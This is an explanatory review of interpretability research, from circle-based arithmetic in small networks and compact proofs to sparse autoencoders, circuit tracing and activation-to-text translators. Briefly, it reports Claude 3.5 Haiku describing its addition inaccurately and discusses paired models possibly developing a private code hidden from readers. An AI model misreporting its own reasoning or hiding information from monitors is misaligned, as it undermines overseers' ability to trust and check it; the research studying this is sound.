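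The successful cases may also have been easier than they looked. Law 650 allows only one kind of operation, simple enough to describe in a sentence, so Kinyon and Le Floch had a simple fact to find. Wolfram's axiom generates all of basic logic, and there is no comparably simple fact to find. That may be why naming common expressions helped Le Floch but not Wolfram. Le Floch's f worked because the law becomes a short rule about f, which a reader can apply repeatedly. Even a very common expression may have no such rule.

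## Small networks explained in full

A neural network gives people less to start from than a proof does, but researchers have explained a few very small networks almost completely. The best known does addition.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the networks behind language models, to add whole numbers modulo 113. This means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 50 + 80 = 130 becomes 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. For each pair, it gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers, and the answer with the highest score is its output.

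At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on all other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it quickly became almost perfect on those other pairs too. It had evidently learned a general method, which Nanda and colleagues identified.

The method places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Each number becomes an angle, and the network stores the angle's cosine and sine. Adding numbers then corresponds to adding angles, and going past a full turn has the same effect as taking the remainder. The network holds only cosines and sines, so it combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

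```
cos(α + β) = cos α × cos β − sin α × sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α × cos β + cos α × sin β
```

On one of the network's circles, each number is 14/113 of a turn, or about 44.6°, further round than the one before. Leaving out whole turns, the sum 50 + 80 goes like this:

```
50 is at  70.1°    cosine 0.34    sine  0.94
80 is at 328.1°    cosine 0.85    sine −0.53

cosine of the sum = 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) = 0.79
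sine of the sum   = 0.94 × 0.85 + 0.34 × (−0.53) = 0.62
```

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, the angle for 17 on this circle. The network uses a similar identity to score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 38.2°. The score is 1 for 17 and lower for every other number.

One circle would leave little margin for error, because eight steps of 44.6° make almost a full turn. The wrong answer 25 lands only 3.2° from the correct answer, 17, and scores 0.998 compared with 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with steps of 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5, while 25 scores 1.4 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

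Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. They replaced its scores for every pair and every answer, about 1.4 million numbers, with a weighted sum of five cosines. The sum captured 95% of the variation in the scores and made the network's predictions slightly better. Removing any one of the five frequencies clearly worsened the predictions, and removing everything else improved them. The account is less complete for individual units, since only 433 of the 512 units in the network's main layer closely follow a single circle.

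The account also explained the sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on its circles and found that the circles started to form after about 1,400 passes, when the network still did poorly on new pairs. Training also shrank the weights steadily, which favoured the circles because they need smaller weights than memorised answers do. Performance on new pairs jumped at the end, as the memorised answers disappeared.

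### Finding the right concept

This account is short because people already had the concept of rotation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) can therefore explain the central trick in one sentence: the cosine of 370° is the same as the cosine of 10°. The network represents each input number as a list of 128 numbers, and nobody would see a circle by reading them. Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, a standard tool for splitting a pattern into regular waves.

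Using the wrong concept can mislead researchers, as it did with multiplication. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime also generalise well, but their activations seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the use of the ordinary Fourier transform, which suits addition but not multiplication.

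Multiplication modulo 7 becomes addition if we write every remainder except 0 as a power of 3. The successive powers are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5, and indeed 12 − 7 = 5. If we arrange the remainders around a circle in this order, multiplying them means adding angles again. With this ordering, the networks' activations use only a few frequencies, and the explanation is hardly longer than the one for addition. It required no new mathematics, since this way of turning multiplication into addition had been known for centuries.

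### The clock and the pizza

A network can contain circles without adding angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found two kinds of network that used circles differently. They call the angle-adding method "the clock" and the other method "the pizza".

In the pizza method, the network averages the two points to get their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both make 6, and both midpoints lie on the line that runs from 3 to 9. The sum 8 + 10 makes 18, which is also 6 o'clock, and its midpoint lies on the same line. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

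With w as the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two methods give a possible answer c these scores:

```
clock:   cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza:   |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))
```

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, the midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, so the method can't tell the two sums apart, even though one makes 8 and the other 10. The pizza network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle, it got 33% of sums right, and with three it got 91%.

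The researchers noticed the difference because the clock formula implies that the score of the right answer shouldn't depend on how far apart a and b are, and in one kind of network it clearly did. When they kept a single circle in that network, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in its scores, while the pizza formula explained 99%. A researcher who tested only the clock formula would have found a fairly good fit, but the explanation would not have been faithful, meaning that it partly matched the network's outputs without describing how the network produced them.

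A network's architecture affects which method it learns. The clock method requires multiplying activations, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism, the part that combines information from different positions in the input. The pizza method requires only absolute values, which are easy to build from units that replace negative totals with zero. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the learned method switched sharply from one to the other. Some networks used neither method and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

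### Arithmetic in language models

In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed that three mid-sized language models also add with a version of the clock. They reported that the models represent numbers on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described the arithmetic of similar models as a "bag of heuristics". They found units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer in a certain range, and that together raise the score of the right answer.

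These descriptions may partly agree. A unit that responds whenever the answer ends in 5 applies a simple rule, but its response also follows a wave that repeats every ten numbers. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used something in between. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another, then combined them to get 95. When it was asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was the school method of carrying the 1. None of these studies accounts for everything the models compute when they add, and all of them looked at models much weaker than today's.

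### Networks that combine shuffles

Addition modulo 113 is a group, a set of reversible moves in which doing any two moves in a row has the same effect as a single move in the set. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group, in which the order of the moves matters. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the work of Nanda and colleagues to networks that learn such groups. Its explanation replaces rotations with matrices, one or more for each shuffle, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other.

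Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on shuffles and reached a different explanation, in which the network tracks partial facts about where cards go. If one shuffle moves the top card to third place and the next moves the third card to the bottom, the combination must send the top card to the bottom. Enough facts like this identify the combined shuffle. In 2024 Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross found structure that both groups had missed and used it to partly reconcile the two explanations.

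Each explanation had looked convincing on the evidence its proponents collected, so Wu's team wanted a stricter test. They turned their own explanation into a proof that the network was accurate. They could not get a useful guarantee of accuracy from the earlier explanations alone.

### Proofs that test an explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests an explanation of a network by using it to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some number. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a very long time and, like tracing all 13 cases of the sorting program, gives no insight. A proof with no steps guarantees only an accuracy of at least 0%. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than the exhaustive one and still guarantees an accuracy well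 above 0%.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The argument has to hold for every network of the same design, whatever its weights, so a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by how many operations the program performs, and its tightness by dividing the guaranteed accuracy by the true accuracy.

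Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. All the networks work the same way. Each gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies whatever it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 49. The order of the numbers in the input makes almost no difference.

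The table shows three of the 102 kinds of proof that Gross and colleagues tried. The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks.

| How the proof works | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's parts separately and ignore order | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

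The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowered the guarantee by 25 more points. Across all their proofs, Gross and colleagues found that shorter ones used more of the explanation, and they saw signs that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

The guarantees weaken because a proof has to allow for the worst way the unexplained parts of the networks could combine. Although the main pattern in the networks' attention is about 600 times as strong as the next one, the rest of the weights still contribute small amounts that follow no known pattern. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each raise or lower a score by 0.1. If they vary independently, they will usually change the total by about 1, but a proof has to allow for a change of 10. The worst case grows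 quickly as networks get larger. Even in these tiny networks, treating the unexplained parts more crudely reduced one guarantee from 63% to about 0.0003%.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this method rewards both accuracy and simplicity, as we would want when judging an explanation. It would also have helped with the pizza network, where someone relying on the clock explanation would have had to treat a quarter of the variation as error. But the length of these proofs measures work for a computer. Two million operations are few compared with 140 trillion but still too many for a person to read, though a person can read the argument behind the proof.

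### Unexplained networks with a few hundred weights

The Alignment Research Center asks for an estimate of the network's accuracy instead of a proof. The estimate can treat small errors as cancelling out when there is no reason to expect them to reinforce each other, but it has to come from the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives the rule as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. An estimate that follows this rule is called "mechanistic", though Winer admits that the word has no precise definition. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes.

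In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center released a set of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The post that introduces them, *AlgZoo*, concentrates on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has ten weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the position of the smaller one. The researchers built an ideal version by hand. If it reads x and then y, its two units end up holding max(0, y − x) and max(0, x − y). Subtracting the second from the first gives y − x, which is positive exactly when x is smaller.

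The trained network does nearly the same thing, but for some inputs it weights x and y slightly unequally, by about one part in 2,000. It therefore makes mistakes on about one list in 13,000, when x and y are almost identical. The researchers calculated this error rate from the weights in a handful of operations, whereas estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

They also measure how much their explanation relies on coincidence, in bits, where one bit is as surprising as correctly guessing a coin toss. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits, and comparing x's weighting with y's in different regions takes another 26. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much as training had to get right, so the centre considers the network fully understood. In a deeper network, a region-by-region explanation would use far more bits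 than the weights contain, so the centre would not count it as understanding even if every check succeeded.

The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The centre says it "more-or-less" understands this one. The one after that has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers have worked out five of its 16 units but have not explained the whole network. One unit holds roughly the largest number seen before the latest one. Another compares the latest number with the largest of all but one of the earlier numbers. This is sensible because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

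The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. However, they could not match most of the trained network's units to the 22 units in the hand-built one. Most of the trained network's other 11 units are more densely connected, and small errors in the description of each unit add up. So the researchers know a good way to do the task and can see traces of it in the trained network, but they can't derive the 95.3% figure from the weights. They have challenged others to find a method that estimates this figure as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

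Volunteers have found that the network is always right when all but the two largest numbers are set to zero, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause its mistakes. But most of what they learned came from watching the network run. At the end of August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still presented these networks as uninterpreted.

The centre has had more success with untrained networks. In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a method for estimating the average output of a network with random weights. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method tracks the overall distribution of activations from layer to layer, which stays close to a bell curve when the weights are random. Training creates departures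 from this curve, and the method has no rule for choosing which of them to track.

Deeper networks are harder even with random weights. In June, the Alignment Research Center set up a contest for networks with eight hidden layers, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The blogger jamesrahenry reports in *predicting a network without running* that sampling was still ahead in the first phase. Two teams had also found that multiplying one formula's answers by about 0.992 made the answers three times as accurate, but nobody could explain why.

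On 4 December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) gave up a conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always beat sampling by at least a small margin, because an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample. The counterexample doesn't refute the centre's main conjecture, that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling, but it made the researchers slightly less confident in that conjecture. Hilton and colleagues checked the counterexample in Lean and understood it well enough to see that it was a real obstacle, but they chose to publish a short AI-generated summary rather than write it up properly.

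### What small networks suggest about large ones

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The network that adds modulo 113 has more than 200,000 weights, about 500 times as many as the one the Alignment Research Center could not fully explain. It is easier to explain because it repeats one regular pattern that mathematicians had already studied thoroughly. Finding the second-largest number is just as simple a task to describe, but the network that does it doesn't follow any single known pattern.

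The standards differ too. Nanda and colleagues were satisfied when five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the scores and the network still worked without the rest. The Alignment Research Center wants to calculate how often the network is wrong. That may depend on the details that Nanda and colleagues could leave out, so an explanation that teaches someone the method can still be too rough to predict the mistakes.

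Large language models easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so the centre argues that anyone who hopes to fully understand them must first be able to explain these small networks. This seems right, though a partial explanation of a large model can still teach us something useful, as the work on arithmetic shows. The small cases also suggest how partial explanations go wrong. Zhong and colleagues could reject the clock because they had a rival formula and could check every sum, but researchers have neither advantage for most of what a language model does.

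People also can't do this work by hand for every part of a large model. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual effort for one network and one task. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director describes two bets behind its plan to automate the search for explanations. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. This belief is close to Gowers's no-coincidence principle. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which the director thinks is less likely than not.

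## Features extracted from large networks

A program that searches for explanations of a large network must build them from parts. The obvious candidates are the network's individual units, called neurons. In the early 2020s, many researchers decided that neurons were too muddled to use and trained additional networks to extract clearer parts, called features. In 2026, several groups disputed that decision.

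### More features than dimensions

Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, which researchers call polysemanticity. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The two are easy to confuse, and the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways a neuron could come to respond to unrelated things.

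A layer with two neurons has two dimensions, because we can plot its two activations as a point on a flat page. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), very small networks fitted extra features into such spaces by arranging their directions in regular shapes, including triangles and pentagons. A pentagon gives two neurons room for five features:

```
          neuron 1   neuron 2
cats        1.00       0.00
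cars        0.31       0.95
poems      −0.81       0.59
chess      −0.81      −0.59
rain        0.31      −0.95
```

Neuron 1 responds to cats, cars and rain, so someone who studied it alone might give up on interpreting it. But the network can tell the five features apart. A text about cats produces the activations 1 and 0. To read a feature, we multiply each activation by that feature's number in the same column and add the results. This gives 1.00 for cats, 0.31 each for cars and rain, and −0.81 each for poems and chess. If the network then subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces negative totals with zero, only the reading for cats stays above zero, at 0.69. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this kind of correction removes small interference but also shrinks the true values.

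The trick fails when several features are present together. A text about cats and poems produces the activations 0.19 and 0.59. After the same steps, cats and poems both come out as zero and cars comes out as 0.31, although the text doesn't mention cars. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. Features in language are plausibly sparse, since a sentence involves very few of the things a model has learned about. A real layer also has thousands of dimensions, which leave room for many more directions with much smaller overlaps.

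### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the list of features when all it has is the activations. It is a separate, simple network that turns a list of activations, x, into a longer list of feature values, f, and then turns f into a copy of x:

```
f    = max(0, E(x − b) + c)
copy = D f + b

Training minimises   |x − copy|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + ...)
```

Training sets the tables of weights E and D and the constants b and c. The first part of the last line penalises an inaccurate copy, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the designers limit its length so that training can't reduce the second penalty just by making the directions longer. Some newer versions drop that penalty and keep only the largest few feature values.

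In the pentagon example, the point (1, 0) equals both 1 × cats and 1.62 × cars + 1.62 × rain. The penalty is λ for the first and 3.24λ for the second, so the autoencoder selects cats. For the text on cats and poems, the two directions add up to 0.62 × cars. This has a smaller penalty than using both cats and poems, so the autoencoder incorrectly selects cars. Its results are reliable only to the extent that features rarely occur together.

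*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer. A rater scored neurons and features from 0 to 14 for how clearly they stood for something. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Results like this persuaded much of the field to study features instead of neurons, and within a year Anthropic had extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models.

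### From features to a graph

A list of features describes the information present at one point in a network, but not how the network computes the information at the next point. In a transformer, attention moves information between words, and blocks of neurons called MLPs process the information at each word. Both add their results to a running total known as the residual stream.

A transcoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that imitates an MLP. According to *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), it usually learns to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs a single set of activations. The transcoder does this through sparse features, so a researcher can see which features the MLP's output depends on.

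*Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, used transcoders to trace how a model produces a whole answer. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. They replace the model's MLPs with it to make a "replacement model". Then they run the original model on a prompt, record its attention patterns, and hold them fixed. They also add the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's as an error term, so that the replacement gives the same answer as the original.

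With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a product of numbers. The researchers calculate all these effects and draw the strongest as arrows in an attribution graph. The arrows connect the words of the prompt, the features, the error terms and the possible next words.

The best-known graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The word "Dallas" activates features connected with Dallas, which activate features connected with Texas. The word "capital" activates features that raise the scores of many capital cities. The Texas features and the capital features both activate a feature that raises the score of "Austin". A weaker arrow runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model also seems to have a shortcut that bypasses the Texas features. The graph is easy to read partly because people named the features,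 merged similar ones into groups, and left out most of the weaker arrows.

### What the graphs leave out

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most of the examples they published came from that quarter.

The error terms are one reason. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the paper, reports that the largest transcoder matched the original model's most likely next word on 50% of prompts. Two scores indicate how much is missing from a particular graph. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and words instead of error terms, weighted toward the nodes that matter most to the answer. The replacement score is the share of the influence from prompt to answer that never passes through an error term. The post *automated circuit interpretation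 via probe prompting* gives a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53 for graphs about capital cities in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model.

The second score is lower because errors build up along a path. If error made up 17% of the input at each step, 57% of the influence would get through three steps free of error, and only 16% would get through ten. This simple calculation suggests that longer chains of reasoning would be much harder to trace than the two steps from Dallas to Austin.

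Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph also can't show why attention connected one word to another, though it can include the information carried between them. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the graphs to show which pairs of features produce an attention pattern.

Researchers elsewhere have rebuilt the method for open models. According to the feature-browsing site Neuronpedia, one free library supports models with up to four billion weights. But the two largest corporate teams have lowered their ambitions. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to break models down completely into interpretable parts, and now concentrates on work that could help AI safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a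 similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neither team has dropped the older tools, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still includes new kinds of sparse autoencoder.

### Features that change from run to run

If a sparse autoencoder finds the units that a network uses, training it twice should give the same units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting values. In one pair of autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features matched. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features were less consistent than those that use the penalty. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

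Later evidence makes the 30% figure look less damaging. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in a new run. The features that reappear account for most of the accuracy in copying the activations and preserving the model's predictions. Those that don't reappear have little effect and tend to respond to the surface form of rare pieces of text. Although these features change between runs, they tend to lie within the same regions of activation space. Similarly, two surveyors can agree about a field while describing it with different axes, one using north and east, the other north-east and north-west. A report that gave special meaning to "north-east" would be describing a surveyor's choice of axes.

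The size of the dictionary, meaning the number of features an autoencoder is allowed, also affects which features it learns. A small dictionary might have one feature for cities in Texas, while a larger one might split it into separate features for Dallas, Houston and Austin. Neither dictionary is wrong, and no size is obviously the correct one.

A more troublesome effect is absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for cities and a specific one for Dallas. The autoencoder incurs a smaller penalty if it builds "city" into the Dallas direction and leaves the general feature off for Dallas. The general feature then responds to every city except Dallas. A researcher who saw that it was inactive could easily conclude that the model had not recognised Dallas as a city, when the autoencoder's penalty was the cause.

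In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. Classifiers that could use only the autoencoders' features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar kinds. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

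Kenny Peng and colleagues replied that year that sparse autoencoders are suited to discovering unknown concepts rather than detecting known ones. They argued that if labelled examples of a concept already exist, a classifier trained on those examples should detect it better. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the instability more important, because a researcher searching for unknown concepts has no independent way to tell which features belong to the model and which come from the autoencoder.

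### The case for neurons

The problems with learned features would matter less if researchers could use neurons instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with learned features on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for instance, a model should prefer "like" to "likes". They kept a small set of units working normally, replaced every other unit's activation with its average, and checked whether the preference remained. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were almost enough to reproduce it, much the same as with learned features.

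Earlier comparisons made neurons look far worse because they used the output of the MLP, where the model has already mixed the neurons' activations together. Arora and colleagues used the activations from just before the mixing and needed sets of neurons about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap by better estimating how much each neuron matters. They also found small groups of neurons that play the same role as the Texas features, without an extra network or error terms.

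In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 from the start. According to Cammarata, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things usually began with one thing and extended to related ones. For example, one neuron went from "iy" to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

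Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job. The neuron for cats and cars is an example of the difficulty. Cammarata's new explanation, given in the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), is that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. This may be the real reason, or it may be a resemblance someone found afterwards, since almost any two things have something in common. Predicting what else the neuron will respond to would test the explanation. In the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

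In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one version of Qwen, choosing them afresh each time the model ran. The model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and across the Gemma 3 family that share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per word as the smallest. Even if each neuron has one clear function, a person would have to read thousands of descriptions to account for a single word.

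Part of the old evidence against neurons as interpretable units came from looking at what activates them and not at how they affect the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the Bible. In both cases the neuron raises the score of the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

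Linsefors (2026) suggests a compromise in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. The residual stream, the model's shared running total, has to carry information for every layer and strongly needs compression, so overlapping directions are likely there. If neurons overlapped too, there would probably be too much interference for the model to work. On this view, the pentagon is a fair picture of the residual stream but not of the neurons that read from it and write to it. That would explain why both sides have good evidence, and sparse autoencoders would still be useful in the residual stream.

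### Testing an account by swapping values

Causal abstraction provides a standard for testing explanations of a network, whichever units researchers choose. Each explanation consists of a simple algorithm with named intermediate values and a map of where the network stores each value. The explanation is true of the network if swapping those values inside the network changes its output in the same way that swapping them in the algorithm changes the algorithm's output.

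The account of the Dallas graph has two steps:

```
state  = the state that contains the city
answer = the capital of that state
```

To test it, we run the model on the Dallas prompt and on the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. In the Dallas run, we then replace the value for "state" with the value from the Oakland run. The algorithm now has "California" as the state, so it predicts "Sacramento". If the model relied only on the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, the swap would not change its answer. Anthropic's researchers made this swap in 2025 by turning down the Texas features and turning up the California ones, and the model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

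One successful swap supports the account for one pair of cities. The account holds exactly only if every swap works, and the shortcut is a reason to expect some to fail. Researchers therefore usually report the percentage of swaps that have the predicted result.

The result also depends on the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can match any neural network to any algorithm. Suppose the network's activations are slightly different for every city. An unrestricted map could look up the pattern for Dallas, label it with whatever intermediate value the algorithm calls for, and translate any swap into a pattern that produces the predicted answer. All the swaps would then succeed, but the map would be doing the computation. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues achieved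 perfect scores on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

The usual reply is that researchers must restrict the maps, normally to linear ones, which can only multiply activations by fixed numbers and add them up. The features in the pentagon are linear, and so are the cosines and sines in the network that adds on a circle. The philosophical paper *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores such a value nonlinearly. However, researchers have found "onion" representations that a linear map can't read in some small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols.

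Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. A linear map may miss something real, but once we allow more complicated maps, we have no principle for deciding how much complexity is too much. One option is to count the map as part of the explanation. A two-line algorithm that needs a map with a billion entries is then a very long explanation, just as a 17-million-line proof is still long if we give it a one-word name.

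### How well labels predict activity

Names such as "Texas" are also hypotheses. Researchers test a label by giving it to a person or language model that hasn't seen the unit's activations and asking them to predict when the unit will be active. Early results for neurons were poor. By Cammarata's account, a 2023 OpenAI project that labeled neurons automatically found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

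Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to experiment on neurons and then describe them. Using only a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then substituted activations that a language model had guessed word by word from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

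Predictions based on a neuron's label can be 95% accurate and still be wrong about most of the passages they pick out, if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to one passage in 1,000, and the predictions are wrong for 5% of the passages that activate it strongly and 5% of those that don't. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, they will probably pick out the right one, along with about 50 others.

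A label can also predict a neuron's activity well without describing what the neuron contributes to the output. For example, the automatic description of the neuron that promotes "John" covers the inputs that activate it but never mentions John. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that, for practical monitoring, neurons chosen this way detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually not as well as trained classifiers. Google DeepMind had found much the same with learned features.

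### Translating activations into sentences

Labels describe one unit at a time, and a person still has to combine hundreds of them. Since at least 2024, researchers have also trained language models to describe a whole set of activations in ordinary sentences.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses the same idea as a sparse autoencoder but replaces the list of features with text. One language model receives the activations from a single point in a prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second model tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Both models first train on summaries of text, after which the descriptions capture 30–40% of the variation in the activations. Further training raises this to 60–80%.

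The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstructions from the altered descriptions were nearly as accurate, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing did get worse as training went on.

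They also tested whether the descriptions are related to the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and often used "mouse" or "house" instead, though only about half the attempts worked cleanly. This is the same kind of test as the swap of Texas for California, but here the researchers made the change by editing an English description.

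Translating activations into English also requires a very complicated map, and the descriptions contain many falsehoods. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) distinguishes descriptions that lose information from descriptions that add plausible details the activations don't support. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions from activations on a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text had not mentioned. General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. But the researchers could measure this only for claims about the input, which can be checked against the original text. Nobody has a similar way to check claims about what the model was planning or suspected.

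*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a related tool that answers questions about activations. The user inserts the activations into a prompt and asks, for example, what language a text is in. Questions make it easier to find a specific fact, but the oracle can also use them to guess the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by about 10% in either direction.

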